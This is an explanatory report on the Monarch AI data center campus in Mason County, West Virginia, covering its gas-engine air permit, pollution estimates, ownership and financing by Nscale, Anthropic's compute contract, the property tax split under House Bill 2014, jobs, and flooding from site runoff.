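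Opponents cannot appeal until the department makes a final decision. They would then have 30 days to appeal to the state's Air Quality Board, and could go to court after that. In August 2026, courts dismissed challenges to the air permit for another data center, in Tucker County, and to the redactions in its application (Schulz 2026, *Community, Conservation Groups Ask Courts To Properly Review Challenges To Data Center*). The dismissals were on procedural grounds, so they do not settle whether the permit was sound.

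### What can Nscale build without a permit?

Nscale can't install the engines at Monarch until it has an air permit, but Caterpillar could deliver them before then. Federal rules for major sources let a developer clear and grade land, order equipment and store it on the site without a permit. The developer may not begin permanent work on anything that will emit pollution, which has traditionally included pouring the foundations for an engine.

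Buildings are a less clear case. The EPA long took a broad view of what counted as part of a polluting unit. But in September 2025, it told regulators in Arizona that a chipmaker could build non-emitting parts of a factory before receiving an air permit, and said it planned to write that interpretation into its rules. Under this approach, Nscale could build computer halls while the department considered the engines.

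The boundary is hard to draw because each wing of the campus has its own engines, so the computer hall and the power plant are closely connected. Walls around the computers would probably be acceptable, but engine foundations probably would not.

Meanwhile, the campus was about to move from site preparation to building construction in September, according to *Monarch Compute Campus to go vertical soon* (Jenkins, 2026). The earthwork falls under separate water rules. In July, state inspectors found that runoff had overwhelmed the site's controls and contributed to flooding next door, according to *Data Center Development Faces State Intervention For Failing To Prevent Flooding* (Schulz, 2026).

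Nscale bears the risk of anything it builds before the permit is issued. If the department required taller exhaust stacks or a different layout, the company would have to pay for the changes.

### The Sierra Club's list

On November 19, 2026, West Virginia Public Broadcasting reported on *Artificial Intelligence, Real Pollution*, a new national study by the Sierra Club, an environmental group that campaigns against fossil fuels (*Sierra Club Lists Mason County Data Center As Potential Top Polluter*, 2026). The study estimates how much gas plants for data centers could add to carbon dioxide emissions by 2030 and divides the plants into three groups.

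| Group | Carbon dioxide per year | How the Sierra Club estimated it |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers on the public grid | 170 million tons | Tracked 351 GW of planned gas plants and assumed 40 percent of their power goes to data centers |
| The twelve on-site gas projects with the highest emissions | Nearly 180 million tons | Added up figures from air permit applications |
| All other on-site gas projects | 331 million tons | Filtered a database kept by the Environmental Integrity Project, another campaign group |

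Monarch is one of the twelve projects, which would together have more than 45 GW of gas generation. It would have about 5 percent of that capacity. If the Sierra Club used the 11 million tons in Monarch's permit files, the campus would account for about 6 percent of the group's emissions, so its emissions per gigawatt would be somewhat above average. Small engines are less efficient than big combined-cycle plants and leak more methane.

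According to a footnote, the Monarch application covers only 2.1 GW of the 8 GW the developer has proposed, so the ranking leaves out most of what Nscale eventually hopes to build. The ranking also depends on the twelve projects getting built. The Sierra Club writes that the projects "are permitted to emit" the 180 million tons, but Monarch's application was still pending.

The estimates for the other two groups are less certain. Nobody knows whether data centers will take 40 percent of the power from the planned grid plants, and many announced on-site projects may never be financed. These uncertainties affect the national total, but they barely affect Monarch's place in the list, which is based on the developer's own application.

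### "Potential, not actual"

Nick Preservati, director of the West Virginia Office of Energy, responded that the maximum figures are in line with, and "in some cases below," what existing power plants emit. He added that the Sierra Club acknowledges limitations in its study. Meadows objected that the group ranks Monarch by its potential emissions, and said it would be fairer to use the plant's actual emissions once it is running.

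Both arguments can be tested against state records for two coal plants. The West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection's *Title V Fact Sheet R30-03300015-2025* covers Harrison, a plant of roughly 2 GW, and its *Title V Fact Sheet R30-02300003-2021* covers Mt. Storm. Each lists the plant's potential emissions and its actual emissions for one year.

| Tons per year | Nitrogen oxides | Formaldehyde |
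|---|---|---|
| Monarch, potential | About 1,500 (estimate) | 299 |
| Harrison, potential | 42,068 | 14 |
| Harrison, actual in 2024 | 5,527 | 1 |
| Mt. Storm, potential | 9,542 | Not compared |
| Mt. Storm, actual in 2020 | 1,969 | Not compared |

Preservati is right about several pollutants. Monarch would probably emit much less nitrogen oxide than Harrison does. It would also emit very little sulfur dioxide, because pipeline gas contains hardly any sulfur. Harrison released 14,224 tons of sulfur dioxide in 2024. But Monarch would emit about as much carbon dioxide as a large coal plant.

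Formaldehyde, which makes up nearly half of Monarch's potential hazardous emissions, is the exception to Preservati's comparison. Monarch's potential formaldehyde emissions are 21 times Harrison's potential and about 300 times what Harrison emitted in 2024. A coal boiler gives its fuel much more time to burn than an engine cylinder does, so little formaldehyde remains.

The coal figures give Meadows's objection some support. Harrison emitted 13 percent of its potential nitrogen oxides and 3 percent of its potential sulfur dioxide. But the gap between actual and potential emissions is likely to be much smaller at Monarch. Coal plants run less when power is cheap, and their listed potential can be based on old limits that are far looser than what their pollution controls achieve. Monarch would run all year for one group of customers, and its potential emissions are already calculated with the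 catalysts working.

With no grid connection, the plant cannot generate more than its customers use. The campus's peak demand is 1.8 GW, or 83 percent of what the engines can produce, and its average demand might be 75 percent. Actual emissions should therefore be about three-quarters of the potential, or some 8 million tons of greenhouse gases and 224 tons of formaldehyde. Emissions would be lower in the first years if the campus filled slowly. Formaldehyde emissions would have to be about a thirtieth of their potential to fall below the major-source threshold, and no plausible pattern of use would reduce them that much.

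Waiting for measurements, as Meadows suggests, would also defeat the purpose of a construction permit. Regulators use potential emissions because they have to decide before the plant is built. Once hundreds of engines are running, it is expensive to change their exhaust systems and nearly impossible to move the engines.

People arguing about the plant have also confused two kinds of pollution. The Sierra Club ranked the twelve projects by emissions of carbon dioxide, which affects the global climate but does not harm people who breathe it outdoors. Meadows answers with figures for hazardous pollutants, which mainly affect people nearby. A Point Pleasant resident could reasonably worry about formaldehyde regardless of where the plant ranks for carbon dioxide.

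### What would people breathe?

If Monarch needs a PSD permit, its application must include a model that uses weather records, terrain and the position of each stack to predict how much pollution reaches the ground.

That model would cover nitrogen dioxide, fine particles and other pollutants with national air-quality standards. Formaldehyde has no such standard, and the federal rules limit how much of it each engine emits but not its concentration in the air outside the plant. The department could therefore properly find that Monarch meets every federal requirement without establishing how much formaldehyde its neighbors would breathe.

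A rough calculation gives an idea of the scale. The potential 299 tons a year is about 8.6 grams a second. Suppose a wind of 3 meters a second spreads it evenly through a slice of air 2 kilometers wide and 500 meters high. The concentration would rise by

8.6 grams per second ÷ (3 × 2,000 × 500 cubic meters per second) = about 3 micrograms per cubic meter.

Outdoor air in the United States often contains 1 to 3 micrograms already. In a 2024 assessment, the EPA set 7 micrograms as a level people could breathe for a lifetime without appreciable risk of harm other than cancer. It assumes that any exposure adds some cancer risk.

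By this estimate, formaldehyde just downwind of the plant could be about twice the usual level. The yearly average at any one house would be lower, because the wind changes direction. On still nights the level could be higher for some hours, because cold air settles in the Ohio valley and traps pollution near the ground. The estimate could easily be several times too high or too low, and a proper model would improve on it. Still, it suggests that the formaldehyde is neither trivial nor obviously dangerous, and that the state should publish a prediction for the nearest homes.

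Nitrogen oxides and leftover ammonia affect a wider area because they help form fine particles, and nitrogen oxides also help form ozone. Fine particles and ozone can travel hundreds of miles and aggravate heart and lung disease. The Federation of American Scientists' *Advance AI with Cleaner Air and Healthier Outcomes* finds that the health effects of data centers extend across the country, but that some households bear more than 200 times the burden of others. Those findings cover data centers and their power supply in general, so they don't predict the effects on the homes closest to Monarch, but they are a reason to study those homes.

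According to Meadows, Preservati has also argued that jobs and a stronger economy would improve health in a state with high rates of heart disease, diabetes and drug overdoses. That may be true for the people who get the jobs, but the benefits would not necessarily reach households downwind. Oxidation catalysts cost little compared with the rest of the project, so the state does not have to choose between jobs and tighter controls.

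### Carbon storage and the wood-burning plant

Nscale's talk of carbon sequestration, the permanent storage of carbon dioxide underground, comes from the hydrogen project that Fidelis first planned for the site. It is based on an older proposal, some promising local geology and a permit for a different power plant. None of these would capture carbon dioxide from the 864 gas engines.

A small test between 2009 and 2011 showed that the deep rock below the Mountaineer coal plant in Mason County could accept carbon dioxide. AEP, the plant's owner and Appalachian Power's parent company, captured part of the exhaust and stored about 37,000 metric tons of the gas there, which is as much as Monarch's engines would emit in about two days.

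Capturing carbon dioxide from the engines would be difficult. Lean-burn exhaust is about 5 percent carbon dioxide, compared with 12 percent or more from a coal boiler, so a capture plant has to process far more gas for each ton it collects. Nscale would need large ducts to gather the exhaust from hundreds of engines, and a great deal of heat and electricity to run the process. Ross mentions no capture equipment in describing the permit application. Injection wells for storage would need a separate permit, which West Virginia has had the authority to issue since 2025.

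Permit R13-3708, for the wood-burning plant, does involve carbon capture. Trees take carbon dioxide from the air as they grow. If a plant burns the wood, captures and stores the carbon dioxide, and new trees replace the old ones, the process can remove carbon dioxide from the atmosphere overall. How much it removes depends on where the wood comes from, how quickly the forest recovers and how much fuel the operator uses to harvest and transport the wood.

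The West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection's *Air Quality Permit Notice* (2025) lists the plant's potential emissions, including 90.90 tons of nitrogen oxides and 24.01 tons of hazardous pollutants a year. The hazardous total is less than a ton below the major-source threshold. MGS CNP 1 expected to start the plant on January 1, 2029.

That permit does not authorize the gas engines, and the two projects may no longer be closely connected. Tony describes the wood-burning plant as a source of power for undisclosed operations near a hydrogen factory that another Fidelis company had proposed. Two months after the state issued the permit, AIP relaunched Monarch without hydrogen. Nscale then bought AIP, but a Fidelis subsidiary holds the permit, and the announced sale does not establish that Nscale acquired it.

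Nearby residents had trouble evaluating the project even when it was current. MGS CNP 1 blacked out information about its wood-burning operations in the public version of the application, and residents asked how anyone would monitor the emissions.

If someone builds the plant, it could count as an offset for part of Monarch's carbon dioxide, but the engines would still release the same amount of formaldehyde and nitrogen oxides in Mason County.

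## Who owns the project, who will use the power and who pays?

Nscale agreed to buy AIP in March 2026 and now has to raise most of the money for Monarch. The first phase, including the power plant, will cost an estimated $71 billion. Microsoft was going to be the customer but withdrew over the summer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, then signed up for the first of the three buildings. When Nscale filed its prospectus in September, nobody had committed financing for the Anthropic project.

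### How Nscale came to own AIP

AIP was less than seven weeks old when Nscale announced on March 17 that it was buying the company, including the Monarch site. The announcement's headline uses the word "Acquires", but the text describes only a signed agreement. *Latham Advises Nscale on Acquisition of American Intelligence & Power Corporation* (2026), by Nscale's legal adviser Latham & Watkins, also describes only a signed agreement. Neither document gives a price or a closing date.

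Nscale's purchase of AIP has almost certainly closed. In March, The Information still wrote "assuming the AIP deal is completed", but Nscale's subsidiary applied for the air permit in April, and Nscale signed a contract in August to supply computing from the campus. Nscale is very unlikely to have done either before it owned AIP.

AIP became the core of a new division, Nscale Energy & Power, based in Houston. Daniel Shapiro, AIP's chief executive, runs it as Nscale's chief power officer, with Bengt Jarlsjo as deputy. The staff of AIP and Fidelis were also to join the division, so the people who once planned a hydrogen complex at Monarch now work on the gas plant. Nscale did not announce that it was buying Fidelis itself.

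8090 Industries, AIP's other founder, still has a financial interest in the project. It was one of the investors that lent to Nscale in September, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Nscale closed a $3.36B pre-IPO round led by Third Point*.

### What happened to the Caterpillar order?

The order probably passed to Nscale without a new contract. A company that is bought normally keeps its contracts, unless a clause lets the other side cancel after a change of owner. Caterpillar showed no objection, and its electric power chief, Melissa Busen, endorsed the project in a second March announcement. In that announcement, Nscale said it would install enough Caterpillar G3500 series generator sets to reach 2 GW by the first half of 2028.

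It is less clear whether the January terms still apply. In its announcement, Nscale mentions a "strategic collaboration" with Caterpillar but not AIP's purchase agreement or the proposed loan from Caterpillar Financial. In January, that loan still depended on credit checks, and the borrower has since changed. Nscale has far more money than AIP had, but it also has large losses and other debts. The loan is best treated as a possibility until one of the companies confirms it.

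### Microsoft's letter of intent

On the same day as the purchase, Nscale announced that Microsoft had signed a letter of intent for up to 1.35 GW of computing on Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 systems. Each system links 72 GPUs in one rack so that they can work almost as a single machine. Nscale was to deliver the capacity in batches from late 2027.

The plan combined a multi-year contract for computing services with a long-term lease on the data center. Under a services contract, Nscale would own the chips and charge Microsoft for using them. A lease would let Microsoft rent the building, probably with power and cooling, and install its own machines. Nscale did not explain how the two would fit together, but combining them makes sense because chips become outdated within a few years, while a building or an engine can last for decades.

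A letter of intent records the main terms of a deal before the parties sign a contract. It usually binds the parties only on side matters such as confidentiality, and either can decline to sign the final contract. Measured AI describes Microsoft's letter as non-binding and compares it to an option, since Microsoft could take the capacity if it needed it while Nscale bore the cost of building.

Microsoft decided during the summer not to take the capacity, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Channel Insider's *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO* (2026). TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, cites Semafor's account that Microsoft made the decision after reviewing its data center plans, and that Google also turned down the capacity.

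Microsoft has pulled back from Nscale elsewhere too. It declined an optional 700 MW at a Texas campus, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Passed on Nscale's Texas AI Expansion Option, Reuters Reports* (2026). EconoTimes' *Microsoft Withdraws From Nscale’s Planned Essex AI Data Center* (2026) reports that Microsoft also left a planned site in Essex, England, after Nscale learned that the site would not have enough power until the 2030s. But Microsoft remains one of Nscale's two largest customers by contract value, with about $44 billion in agreements at other sites.

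### Anthropic takes the first building

Anthropic's contract covers about 460 MW for six years, starting in late 2027. Nscale would not confirm the details when reporters first asked (Kobie, 2026, in *Reports*). Aker, a Norwegian company that owns part of Nscale, had to tell its shareholders about a contract of that size, and Data Centre Review's *Anthropic reportedly behind Nscale's $45bn AI compute contract* cites Aker's regulatory announcement. The prospectus then valued the Anthropic agreements at up to $44.6 billion (Rijo).

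Three buildings of 460 MW each make 1.38 GW, the figure that Nscale's web page for Monarch, *AI DATA CENTER*, now gives for the first phase. The permit files give a peak demand of 1.8 GW, about 30 percent more, so the 1.38 GW probably covers only the computers, with cooling and electrical losses making up the difference.

Each building has 288 of the 864 main engines. The other 576 would serve two buildings that had no announced customer contract in October. That month, Radar Digital's *Nscale and Anthropic negotiate new US$ 45 billion deal* (2026) reported talks between the two companies about another 460 MW. If Anthropic signs, it will have two-thirds of the first phase.

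Anthropic would also pay for the power, whether or not it appears as a separate item on the bill. The contract works out to about $7.4 billion a year, or roughly $1,850 for each megawatt-hour the computers could use. At the estimated generating cost of $85 per MWh, electricity for the computers and their cooling would cost about 5 percent of the contract price.

### Who has to fund what?

The $71 billion estimate comes from planning documents and includes the on-site power plant, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain’s Nscale*. Chips account for $47 billion. Nscale's page now gives "more than $69 billion" of planned investment, while an earlier version gave "more than $20 billion". The older figure most likely left out the chips, since the $71 billion estimate falls to $24 billion without them.

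The table uses those totals, along with the earlier estimates for the power plant and its fuel.

| Item | Approximate cost | Who has to fund it |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | $47 billion | Nscale, probably with loans secured on the chips |
| Engines, batteries and the rest of the power plant | $4.3 billion | Nscale, perhaps with a Caterpillar loan |
| Buildings, cooling and other work | $20 billion | Nscale |
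| Prosperity Line pipeline | $250 million | Hope Gas |
| Gas | $480 million a year at the expected load | Nscale, from what its customers pay |

Nscale does not need the full $71 billion at once. The first building would take roughly a third of it, about $24 billion, though roads, pipes and other shared work would raise that figure. If Nscale delivers on time, Anthropic's payments over six years would be nearly twice the $24 billion, leaving a large margin for interest and running costs. Nscale's main difficulty is raising the money before the first payment arrives.

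### How much money does Nscale have?

Nscale began as part of Arkon Energy, an Australian bitcoin-mining company that spun it off in 2024. Since then it has raised money quickly.

| Date | Source of money | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Sale of shares, led by Aker | $1.1 billion |
| March 2026 | Sale of shares that valued Nscale at $14.6 billion | $2 billion |
| August 2026 | Secured loan commitments for Texas and North Carolina | About $3 billion |
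| September 2026 | Convertible notes, led by the investment firm Third Point | $2.36 billion |
| Due November 2026 | Investment by Nvidia | $1 billion |
| Not yet priced in mid-November | New York stock market listing | Up to $3 billion |

Aker contributed $285 million in cash and land to the 2025 round for a 9.3 percent stake, according to Bloomberg's *UK’s Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in AI Data Center Frenzy* (2025). The Energy Mag's *Nvidia-Backed Nscale Touts $103 Billion Contract Book Ahead of IPO* gives the March valuation and the August loans. Nscale's convertible notes are loans that turn into shares at a discount when the company lists.

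EconoTimes' *Nscale Estimates Revenue at 14 Times Year-Earlier Level in IPO Filing* (2026) summarizes the latest accounts from an amendment Nscale filed on November 12. The company had $3.58 billion in cash and $5.52 billion in debt at the end of September. For the first nine months of 2026, it estimated revenue of $307.5 million and a net loss of $1.69 billion, about half of it from operations. Interest and changes in the accounting value of its financing probably explain much of the rest.

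The cash, Nvidia's $1 billion and a $3 billion listing add up to about $7.6 billion. Even if Nscale spent all of it on Anthropic's building, it would be about $16 billion short, and it has other sites to pay for. Nscale will have to borrow most of the difference or ask Anthropic to pay part of the price in advance.

Nscale has already arranged a loan of up to $1.2 billion for a smaller site in North Carolina, with up to 40 MW. The loan covers building work, GPUs and networking, and Nscale can draw the money in stages as needed. At the same rate per megawatt, a loan for 460 MW would come to $13.8 billion, but a bank that is comfortable with 40 MW at an existing site may want much better terms to finance a new campus with its own power station.

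Nscale's main evidence for lenders is its contracts, which totaled $103.4 billion at the end of August, including $88.4 billion from Microsoft and Anthropic. Only $2.6 billion of the total was active, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Filing Puts $103.4 Billion in Active and Contracted TCV* (2026). The rest depends on Nscale building the capacity, and The Information's *How Nscale’s Unbuilt Data Centers Undercut Its $35 Billion IPO Pitch* treats the unbuilt sites as a weakness in the company's pitch to investors.

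Nscale's forecasts deserve some suspicion. The Information reported in March that documents Goldman Sachs prepared for investors contained revenue forecasts of $1.5 billion for 2026 and $30 billion for 2027, assuming the AIP purchase went through. Nscale had made a fifth of the 2026 figure after three-quarters of the year. The 2027 figure looks impossible, since Monarch's first computers are not due until late that year. According to TechFeed, Nscale now shows investors an illustrative figure of $18.1 billion a year, which assumes every long-term contract is running.

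### How would a loan tied to deliveries work?

Neither company has disclosed the terms of a Caterpillar loan, but one might work as follows. Suppose each month's batch of engines costs $100 million and Caterpillar Financial lends 80 percent of that, with the engines as security. Nscale would pay $20 million when each batch arrives, and would owe $240 million after three months and $960 million after twelve. At 8 percent, interest on $960 million would be about $77 million a year.

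The arrangement limits Caterpillar Financial's exposure, because the company can stop lending if Nscale misses a payment or breaks another condition. But it doesn't match the debt to the income. Interest starts when an engine arrives, unless the lender agrees to wait, while the engine produces no income until it has a permit, a gas supply and a hall full of working computers.

Engines are fairly good security because, if Nscale defaulted, Caterpillar Financial could take back a 2.5 MW generator set and sell it through Caterpillar's dealers. An unused set would sell for more than a worn one. A half-finished data center in Mason County would be much harder to sell. But if Nscale failed because demand for AI computing had collapsed, other data center developers would be selling generators too, so the value of Caterpillar's security would fall at the same time as its new orders.

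### Who loses if the customer withdraws?

Nscale had no binding commitment from Microsoft, so any money it spent preparing Monarch for Microsoft was at its own risk. Nscale was fortunate that Anthropic wanted the space.

A signed contract offers more protection. EconoTimes reports that Nscale uses "take-or-pay" contracts, under which a customer pays for the agreed capacity whether or not it uses it. Anthropic could not stop paying in 2029 just because it had lost interest. But customers with such contracts do not normally have to pay for computers that never arrive, and they can often cancel after a long enough delay. If a permit or pipeline is late, Nscale could therefore lose the contract as well as the rent.

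If the income stopped, Nscale's shareholders would take the first losses. Unsecured lenders would lose money next, including holders of any notes not yet converted into shares. Lenders with a claim on particular chips or engines would have the best chance of recovering their money, although chips lose value much faster than engines.

Nvidia would lose in several ways because it sells chips to Nscale, owns part of the company and was due to invest another $1 billion in November. Measured AI reports that Nvidia has also guaranteed part of the capital at risk. These ties help Nscale borrow, but they make Nvidia's support weaker evidence of outside demand, since some of Nvidia's money will come back to it as chip sales. Stanciuc estimates that Nvidia holds around $99 billion of shares in companies that buy its chips.

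The end of the contract may be a bigger problem for the power plant than a sudden withdrawal. Microsoft's plan included a long-term lease, whereas Anthropic's contract runs for six years. If Nscale paid for the plant over 20 years at a 10 percent annual return, as in the earlier cost estimate, it would still owe 87 percent of the $4.3 billion after six years. Nscale would then need Anthropic to renew or another customer to move in. It could not run the plant mainly for the grid, because the plant has no grid connection and exports are limited to 10 percent.

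Nscale could avoid this by recovering the plant's full cost during the first contract. That would add about $34 per megawatt-hour to the cost of electricity, which is a large increase for electricity but only about 2 percent of what Anthropic is paying for computing.

### Should one company own both the power and the computers?

Shapiro described the sale to Nscale as the quickest way to build the combined power and computing business that AIP had always wanted. Combining the two makes practical sense. A separate power company would want a signed, long-term customer before it built a 2 GW plant, while a data center developer would want guaranteed power before it signed a contract, so each could wait years for the other. Data Center Frontier's *Nscale Expands AI Factory Strategy With Power, Platform, and Scale* describes AIP's approach as a way around one of the industry's main constraints.

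Common ownership should also make the plant easier to run. Software that smooths the computers' demand would help the plant but slow the chips slightly, so a separate computing company might refuse to use it. Nscale can decide whether steadier demand is worth the slowdown for the business as a whole, although it may still need Anthropic's agreement to change how the chips run.

The danger is that everything then depends on Nscale, which had $33 million in revenue in 2025 and has taken on a power station, a data center and tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips in one place. A data center on the grid could keep running if one power plant failed, but a problem with Monarch's gas supply would stop its computing income. A problem with the computing would also leave the engines with nothing to power, while a utility that lost a customer could sell its power to others.

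An independent owner of the power plant would also have its own money at stake, so it would check whether Nscale could pay its bills. Nscale, in turn, would check whether the plant was likely to be late. With one owner, lenders and shareholders have to make these checks, and they may see only what Nscale discloses. Lenders could insist on putting the plant in a subsidiary with its own accounts and a fixed contract to supply the data center. This would protect the plant from Nscale's debts elsewhere, but the plant would still have no other customer nearby.

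## What will Mason County gain, and what will it bear?

Mason County's schools could gain about $90 million a year in property tax from Monarch and Project Tamarack, and Monarch's first phase may employ 700 people. Most of the tax money will arrive only after the buildings are built, but runoff from the Monarch site already flooded a neighborhood twice in 2026, and most homeowners there have agreed to sell. State law stops the county from regulating the campus, though it leaves the county more of the tax revenue than news reports suggest.

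### Does 70 percent of the tax leave the county?

House Bill 2014 diverts 70 percent of one part of a data center's property tax, although Coyne and West Virginia Public Broadcasting both report that it sends 70 percent of the center's tax revenue to the state.

Property owners in West Virginia pay several levies. Elected officials set a regular levy each year for the county government and the schools. Voters can approve excess levies on top of that, and bond levies to repay borrowing. The West Virginia Code's *Special Rules for Tax Distribution of High Impact Data Centers* applies a special distribution formula only to regular levy revenue from the "increment", the value that the project adds to the property. Money from excess levies stays with the local bodies that imposed them.

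The county's share depends on what its voters have approved. According to the West Virginia Department of Commerce's *County-by-County Tax Distribution*, 57.4 percent of the tax from a Mason County data center goes into the special formula. The table applies the statute's percentages to that amount.

| Recipient | Share of each $100 in property tax |
|---|---|
| Mason County schools, from excess and bond levies | $38.80 |
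| State fund for cutting the personal income tax | $28.70 |
| Mason County government, from the formula | $17.22 |
| All 55 counties, by population | $5.74 |
| Mason County government, from excess and bond levies | $3.80 |
| State infrastructure grants | $2.87 |
| State electric grid fund | $2.87 |

About $60 of each $100 stays in Mason County. The department gives exactly the same percentages for Doddridge County, so one of the two rows may be a copying error. But Mason County's share is close to the 62 to 63 percent that Muchow (2026), a State Treasury analyst, calculated in *Tax Impact of Data Centers on Local Communities* for projects in Berkeley and Putnam counties.

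The 70 percent figure is right for a county with no excess or bond levies, such as Tucker. Schools there would get nothing from a data center, because the formula gives the local 30 percent to the county government.

The statute is less clear about bond levies. It bases bond money only on the property's value before the project, while Muchow also credits schools with bond money from the new buildings. If the state follows the statute literally, schools with bond levies could get less than the Treasury expects.

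Critics are still right that the county gives up a lot. Nearly all the property tax from an ordinary factory goes to local bodies. In rural areas, county commissions normally receive about 40 percent of the regular levy, so a 30 percent share gives them about a quarter less. Lawmakers changed the bill several times before passing it on the last evening of the 2025 regular session, and WV MetroNews (2025) reported that its effect on counties was one focus of the debate.

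The law does protect the revenue in one way, by barring payments in lieu of taxes, in which a developer pays an agreed sum instead of its normal tax bill. According to The Intelligencer, data center owners file their returns with the state's Board of Public Works instead of having the county assess their property. Certified projects still owe municipal taxes and fees, but Monarch lies outside Point Pleasant, so the town would probably collect little unless it annexed the site.

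### Where the $90 million comes from

State Treasurer Larry Pack released the $90 million estimate in October, less than three weeks before Mason County voted on renewing its school excess levy. Jenkins (2026), in *Mason County Schools excess levy election now has annual $90 million consequence*, explains that the schools could keep the new revenue only if they had the levy. Meadows reports that voters renewed it in November and that the estimate covers Monarch and Tamarack but not additional phases.

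For a district of roughly 4,000 pupils, $90 million is about $22,500 each. Putnam County's school board budgeted about $55 million from all its local property taxes for the 2027 fiscal year.

The Treasury's August analysis of the Berkeley and Putnam projects shows how it makes such estimates. It assumes each project is complete, values buildings at cost and computing equipment at 5 percent of cost, and applies the tax rate to 60 percent of the total. The school excess levy in both counties is 91.8 cents per $100 of assessed value.

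At that rate, raising $90 million a year would require about $9.8 billion of assessed value, or $16.3 billion before the 60 percent rule. The developers of the two Mason County projects have announced about $81 billion of investment, with $12 billion for Tamarack and, as Schulz reports, $69.2 billion for Monarch. If the state valued all the equipment at 5 percent of cost, only about $13 billion of the $81 billion would have to be property valued at full cost to reach $16.3 billion. Monarch's first phase alone is expected to cost about $24 billion without its chips, so the Treasury's figure looks conservative if both developers build what they have announced.

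Monarch's share of the $90 million is probably between $60 million and $80 million. If buildings make up 40 percent of Tamarack's cost, as the Treasury assumed for the Berkeley project, Tamarack would bring the schools about $28 million a year, leaving $62 million from Monarch. Dividing the total in proportion to announced investment would put Monarch's share at $77 million. Either way, only about a third of Monarch's share would come from the building Anthropic has agreed to use.

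### What could change the estimate?

AI chips' rapid loss of value would barely affect the tax, because West Virginia values them at 5 percent of their original cost from the start. Monarch's $47 billion of chips would bring the schools about $13 million a year at the rate above. Virginia taxes such equipment much more heavily at first, then lowers its assessed value from 60 percent in the first year to 5 percent from the sixth year on. Ohio and Pennsylvania exempt it completely.

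How the state values the power plant could matter more. Valued at its estimated cost of $4.3 billion, the plant would bring the schools about $24 million a year. If the state valued it like computing equipment, that would fall to about $1.2 million.

Muchow expects the state to value data centers partly by the income they produce. An empty building would then be valued at less than it cost to build, so the schools would share some of Nscale's risk of losing customers. Schulz reports that Matt Irby, the state tax commissioner, told lawmakers in May that it would be years before officials could formally assess a large data center.

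State school aid is another uncertainty. West Virginia bases much of its aid on enrollment and subtracts what the county's regular school levy is expected to raise. It doesn't subtract excess levy revenue, so the $90 million should come on top of existing aid. Losing the regular levy on a data center also hurts schools less than it seems to, because the state would have reduced their aid by much of that amount.

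The calculation works only if the state leaves Monarch's added value out of the subtraction. Otherwise the schools would lose aid because of revenue they never received. At statewide average shares, that loss could approach $80 million a year for the two projects, almost wiping out the gain. The Legislature could also change the aid formula once one small district had far more money than its neighbors.

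School excess levies in West Virginia last at most five years, so voters will have to decide by about 2031 whether to renew this one. They could reasonably ask for a lower rate, given so much new revenue.

If the $90 million estimate and the Commerce Department's percentages are correct, the county government would receive about $49 million a year from the two projects. Around $67 million would go toward cutting the state income tax, which would benefit taxpayers across the state, including those in Mason County.

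### How many jobs?

The figure of 700 permanent jobs comes from the developer. In April, Ross (2026) reported in *Construction ‘weeks away,’ Mason County data center operational in early 2027* that Daniel Shapiro expected 700 people to be working at the first phase in early 2027. Nscale has since moved the first phase to early 2028, so most of those jobs should also come later.

Seven hundred jobs is plausible for three large data center buildings and a power plant that needs mechanics around the clock. That would be substantial in a county of about 25,000 people, although some workers would commute from Ohio or neighboring counties. It is very few for the size of the investment, roughly one job for every $100 million, because most of the money will buy chips made elsewhere.

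Construction will employ many more people for a shorter time. The campus Crusoe is building for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, which is similar in size to Monarch's first phase, had more than 6,000 workers on site in 2025. Monarch could need a similar number if Nscale builds all three buildings at once, and fewer if it builds them in sequence. Many would be electricians and pipefitters who travel from project to project. They would bring business to local hotels and restaurants but could also raise rents.

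Nscale commissioned Ernst & Young to estimate Monarch's economic effects and published the results on August 24 in its *Economic Impact Report* (2026), a page with separate summaries for the state and the county. Such studies usually add jobs at suppliers and local shops to the developer's own, generally take the client's spending plans as given, and rarely subtract workers who leave other local employers. Payroll records would be better evidence if they showed how many people Nscale and its contractors have hired and how many of them live in Mason County.

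The company has also announced an initial gift of $500,000 for science and skilled-trades education in the county. The money could help residents qualify for the jobs, though it is less than 1 percent of what the schools might receive from Monarch in one year.

### Which local rules does the law override?

The State of West Virginia's *High Impact Data Center Program* (2025) lists the local rules that don't apply to a certified data center. Counties and towns can't enforce zoning or land-use rules against it, or restrict its noise, lighting or effect on views. They also can't require local building permits, inspections or licenses, or enforce any other local regulation that would limit the project's construction or operation.

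The West Virginia Center on Budget and Policy's *Five Ways HB 2014 Harms Communities, Local Governments and Schools* (2025) gives essentially the same list from the statute, so the law's supporters and critics agree on what it does. Coyne adds public health policies, which the state's list does not name but the general clause could cover.

Before House Bill 2014, a county without rules for very large data centers could have written some when a developer proposed a power plant with 864 engines. The bill took away that option. The state argues that local governments lost little. According to its *Data Center Principles* (2026), more than 50 of the 55 counties previously had no way to approve, deny or regulate very large data centers. Mason County was very probably one of them.

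Neighboring Putnam County has tried to set terms for data center developers, but state law would make them hard to enforce. In September, after Google announced a data center there, the county commission passed a resolution saying it expects developers to pay their full utility costs, protect water supplies and limit light and noise, according to Johnson (2026), in *West Virginia groups and local governments demand data center oversight*. Jordan Charbonneau, a Putnam resident, called the resolution a good sign but said the law left "not a lot of faith" that it would mean anything. Charbonneau lives on a farm on the route of the gas pipeline to Monarch, in an off-grid home that took three years to build. The project will therefore burden some Putnam residents, though their county will get almost none of its tax revenue.

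The law restricts local governments, but state environmental rules still apply, and the state's list does not stop neighbors from suing over flooding or persistent noise.

### The floods at Meadowlands Estates

Meadowlands Estates is a neighborhood just north of Point Pleasant, next to the construction site. West Virginia Public Broadcasting reports that runoff from Monarch flooded the yard of residents Randy and Marsha Frame in May 2026. It was the first of two floods in the neighborhood.

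Clearing a site removes the plants and loose topsoil that soak up rain. An inch of rain on 100 acres is about 2.7 million gallons, and on bare, compacted ground much of it runs off, carrying soil with it. Builders use barriers and basins to hold the water back until the soil settles out. If a barrier is too small or too weak, the water collects behind it and then escapes all at once.

According to WVDEP (2026), the state's environmental regulator, heavy rain on July 11 built up behind the erosion and sediment controls along the southern edge of the site and overwhelmed them. Muddy water flowed onto neighboring residential properties. Inspectors then found problems with the controls elsewhere on the project.

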